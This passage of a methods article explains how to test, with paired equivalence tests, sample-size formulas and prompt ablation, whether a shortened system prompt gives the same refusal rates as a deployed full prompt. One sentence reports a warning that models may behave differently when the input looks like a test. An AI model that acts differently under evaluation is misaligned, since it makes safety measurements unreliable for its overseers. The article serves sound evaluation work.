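|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt: refuses | 385 | 15 | 400 |
| Full prompt: complies | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 395 | 105 | 500 |

The refusal rate is 80% under the full prompt and 79% under the shortened one. McNemar's test, the usual check for such a difference, uses only the 25 requests on which the decision changed. If shortening had no effect on the overall rate, about half of these changes should go in each direction. A split of 15 to 10 is quite likely by chance (p is about 0.32), so the test finds no significant difference.

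Failing to detect a difference does not show that the prompts are equivalent. The true difference could be larger than 1 point, and the test may have been too small to detect it. To show equivalence, the tester has to rule out differences at least as large as the margin.

Two one-sided tests can do this. One checks whether the data rule out a drop as large as the margin, and the other does the same for a rise. Both must succeed, each at the 5% level. The calculation starts with the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one sample of requests to another. If b and c are the numbers of decisions that changed in each direction, and n is the number of requests:

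standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error of the difference here is √(15 + 10 − 25/500) / 500, or about 1.0 point. The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the difference, from about −2.6 to +0.6 points. Both one-sided tests succeed if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

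| Margin | Ruling out a drop this large | Ruling out a rise this large | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | p = 0.16 | p = 0.001 | Equivalence not shown |
| 3 points | p = 0.02 | p < 0.001 | Equivalent |

The shortened prompt is therefore representative at a margin of 3 points but not at 2. Changing the margin from 2 points to 3 after seeing this table would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

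The failed test at the 2-point margin is inconclusive, because the interval includes differences both inside and outside the margin. It would show that the shortened prompt is unrepresentative only if the whole interval lay outside the margin. The tester can run a larger test, but shouldn't keep adding requests and checking until the prompt passes, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck.

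One of the two tests is enough if the tester only wants to show that the shortened prompt does not overstate the full prompt's refusal rate by 2 points or more. The results from these 500 requests already rule out a rise that large.

A statistically significant difference can also be small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well models solve puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. McNemar's test found a significant difference for four models, but the largest was 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test. With enough requests, a tester will detect even a trivial effect of shortening, so a significance test alone can't show whether a shortened prompt is representative.

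When no decisions change, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so even a test with ten requests would appear to prove perfect equivalence. It is safer to use the share of decisions that change as an upper limit on the difference. If none change in 150 requests, that share is below 2% with 95% confidence, which is enough to show equivalence within a two-point margin.

### How many requests are enough

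The number of requests depends on the margin and on how often decisions change. If the true difference is zero, the number that gives an 80% chance of passing is approximately:

n = share of decisions that change × ((1.645 + 1.282) / margin)²

The 1.645 comes from testing at the 5% level. The 1.282 gives each one-sided test a 90% chance of success, so both succeed about 80% of the time. The two add up to 2.927. If 5% of decisions change and the margin is two percentage points, n is 0.05 × (2.927 / 0.02)², or about 1,070.

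| Decisions that change | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,280 | 1,070 | 480 | 170 |
| 10% | 8,560 | 2,140 | 950 | 340 |
| 20% | 17,130 | 4,280 | 1,900 | 690 |

The 500 requests in the example were therefore far too few for a two-point margin. Even if shortening had made no difference, the shortened prompt would have passed the test only about 28% of the time.

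Singh's similar formula for compressed models uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which would lead to about 773 requests. With that many requests, a good prompt passes each one-sided test 80% of the time but passes both only about 60% of the time, so a tester would too often fail to certify it.

These numbers are also minimums, because they are calculated for the case of no true difference. If the shortened prompt really lowers refusals by 1 point, showing that the drop is less than 2 points takes about 3,100 requests.

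The test needs far fewer requests if both prompts are given the same ones. At a refusal rate of 80%, a two-point margin would require about 6,850 requests per prompt if the requests were different, instead of 1,070. A hard request is hard under both prompts, so its difficulty mostly cancels out when the refusal rates are compared.

Many published comparisons are too small to show whether two conditions give equivalent results. Singh tested 1,398 comparisons between older language models and their compressed versions, using an equivalence margin of two points. Only 4.9% passed the equivalence test, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and the other 69% were inconclusive. Among 309 comparisons of newer models, 78% were inconclusive. Safety tests with a few hundred requests could easily have the same problem.

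When each request has several runs, the tester should average them first, so that each request contributes one difference between the prompts. The interval is then calculated from the spread of those differences. Treating five runs of 500 requests as 2,500 separate requests would usually make the interval too narrow, because repeating a request gives no information about other requests. Alternatively, the tester can fit a mixed model, which estimates the variation between requests and between runs together. In tests with 22 language models, NIST found that mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

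Testing several categories increases the total number of requests again. Suppose the tester wants to claim that a shortened prompt is representative for all six categories of harmful request. If each category has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that all six pass is only 26%, even if the shortened prompt is perfectly representative. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,750 requests in each category instead of 1,070. A tester who can't run that many requests can use wider margins or make claims about fewer categories, but shouldn't merge categories to get a pass.

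### A worked example from agent scaffolds

Gringras's results show what merging can hide. Gringras ran each model directly and inside three scaffolds, collecting 60,112 responses on four benchmarks. These measured social bias, sycophancy, truthfulness, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests. The ReAct scaffold lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold uses a second copy of the model to criticise the first answer. Map-reduce divides a question into parts, answers them separately, and combines the answers.

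The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of safe or correct responses. An asterisk marks results that passed the equivalence test with a two-point margin.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Truthfulness | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Refusals | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |
| All four together | −0.8* | −0.8* | −7.3 |

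ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both passed on the pooled results, but only four of the 12 separate results passed. ReAct lowered the refusal score by 5.2 points, so a tester interested in refusals would have been misled by the pooled result. The multi-agent scaffold passed overall partly because a large loss on the bias benchmark offset gains elsewhere.

Averaging across models hid even larger changes. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's score for resisting sycophancy fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points on the same questions, but the average across models hardly changed.

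The refusal benchmark also combines two kinds of error. Map-reduce raised the average score by 6.7 points, and GPT-5.2's over-refusal fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4's refusal rate for harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

The experiment varied scaffolds, not system prompt length, so its results can't predict the effect of shortening a prompt. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and one of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, helped build the testing software. Excluding Opus reduced the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points. The case for reporting each model and category separately still holds, because the opposite shifts are far too large to be noise.

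### Finding the cause of a failed test

If the shortened prompt isn't representative, the tester needs to know which deletion to undo. Ablation measures the effect of one part of a prompt by removing or restoring it while keeping the rest fixed. A leave-one-out ablation removes one section at a time from the full prompt, while an add-back ablation restores one section at a time to the shortened prompt. No published study seems to have applied both methods to a full deployed prompt.

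Gringras used a form of add-back ablation to learn why map-reduce lowered scores. When the scaffold divided a multiple-choice question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. Restoring them recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. So the missing options were probably a major cause of the loss for some models but not for others. The new version also told the model to consider the options, which may have contributed to the recovery.

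Either method can mislead when instructions interact. In Lantern's full prompt, for example, the title rule and the label ban may both suppress the violence tag. Suppose the tag rate is 60% under the full prompt and 95% under the shortened prompt, which has neither rule. Here are the results if either rule is enough to suppress the tag, and if only the two together suppress it:

| Prompt | Tag rate if either rule is enough | Tag rate if it takes both rules |
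|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 60% | 60% |
| Full prompt without the title rule | 60% | 95% |
| Full prompt without the label ban | 60% | 95% |
| Shortened prompt | 95% | 95% |
| Shortened prompt with the title rule | 60% | 95% |
| Shortened prompt with the label ban | 60% | 95% |

If either rule alone is enough to suppress the tag, removing one from the full prompt changes nothing, so a tester who used only leave-one-out ablation would wrongly conclude that neither rule matters. Add-back ablation leads to the same mistake if suppressing the tag requires both rules, because restoring one alone has no effect.

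The tester should therefore use both methods, look for sections where the results disagree, and then test those sections in pairs. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten sections can be combined in 1,024 ways. Removing and restoring each section once takes only 20 prompts. It is often quicker to start by restoring whole groups, such as all the output rules or all the tool instructions, and to divide only the groups that change the results.

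*OffTopicEval* restored its paragraphs one at a time in a fixed order, so the large jump in refusals after the fifth paragraph may have depended on the four before it. Trying other orders would have helped to check this.

Sometimes no single instruction explains the gap. The prompt's length could be responsible, which the filler control can reveal. The International Network also warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. A bomb request may look more like a test with a three-line prompt than with a complete product prompt. If so, restoring ordinary product text could narrow the gap even though that text contains no relevant rule.

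A repaired prompt needs another test on new requests, because the tester chose the repair for its success on the old ones, and part of that success may have been luck. Suppose a tester tries ten repairs that all differ from the full prompt by exactly the margin. Each has a 5% chance of passing by mistake, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40% if the results are independent. The chance is probably lower when the repairs are similar, but still well above 5%.

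The International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the requests for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final test. Those shares are only a rule of thumb, and an equivalence test needs a large final set. A tester who keeps 30% for the final test would need nearly 3,600 requests in total to have 1,070 for that test. It makes more sense to set aside enough requests for the final test first and use the rest for adjustments.

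### When to test again

A successful test applies to one model and one pair of prompts. The amount of retesting depends on what changes:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, sampling settings or amount of reasoning | The whole test |
| New safety, tool or output rules in the full prompt | The whole test, after updating the shortened prompt |
| New product facts, such as prices | A small check |
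| New judge or new instructions for the judge | Grading of the stored responses from both prompts |
| New language or type of request | The test for that language or type |
| No known change | A small check at regular intervals |

Regular checks are necessary because changes in how a provider runs a model can be hard to detect from overall results, as the International Network notes.

A small check could use 200 requests that the model sometimes refuses. If 10% of decisions change between runs, the check has about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point shift in the refusal rate. It can detect a large change but can't show that the prompts are still equivalent. If it detects a change, a full test should follow.

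The check should include both the full and the shortened prompt. If a model update lowered refusals by 8 points under both, the shortened prompt would still be representative, but the old refusal rate would no longer describe the product. If an update lowered refusals only under the full prompt, a tester who monitored only the shortened prompt would miss the change.

### What to disclose when the full prompt is secret

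A company can publish the results of the comparison without publishing its full prompt. Singh proposes a short reporting standard for compressed models that also works here. The company would state the margin, run the paired equivalence test, report how many individual results changed, compare the sample size with the number required, and release the result for each item. If the prompt is secret, the company could list only a request number for each item and whether the model refused or tagged correctly under each prompt.

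Readers also need the model version, the dates, the shortened prompt, the length of both prompts and the kinds of sections removed. A statement for Lantern might read:

> In November 2026, we sent 1,100 harmful requests to the same model version under Lantern's full prompt and the published shortened prompt. The refusal rate was 0.4 points lower under the shortened prompt (90% interval: 1.5 points lower to 0.7 points higher). This is within the 2-point margin we set in advance. Decisions changed on 5% of requests. We did not test requests in other languages or include the app's filters.

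The company could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full prompt, a short code calculated from the exact text. An auditor who later sees the prompt under a confidentiality agreement can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company tested that version. Anyone with a leaked copy could also use the hash to check whether the copy is exact. To prevent this, the company can add a secret random string to the text before calculating the hash, and give the string to the auditor.

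Readers still have to trust that the company ran the test honestly, unless an auditor repeats it. Outsiders can use the item results to recalculate the interval and look for categories that the company merged, but they cannot confirm that the responses came from the deployed prompt.

Outside testers without the full prompt can't run the equivalence test, and a circulated copy of the prompt is not a reliable substitute. They can still publish the exact prompt they used, say where and when they got it, and report the refusal rate as a result for the model under that prompt, not for the product.
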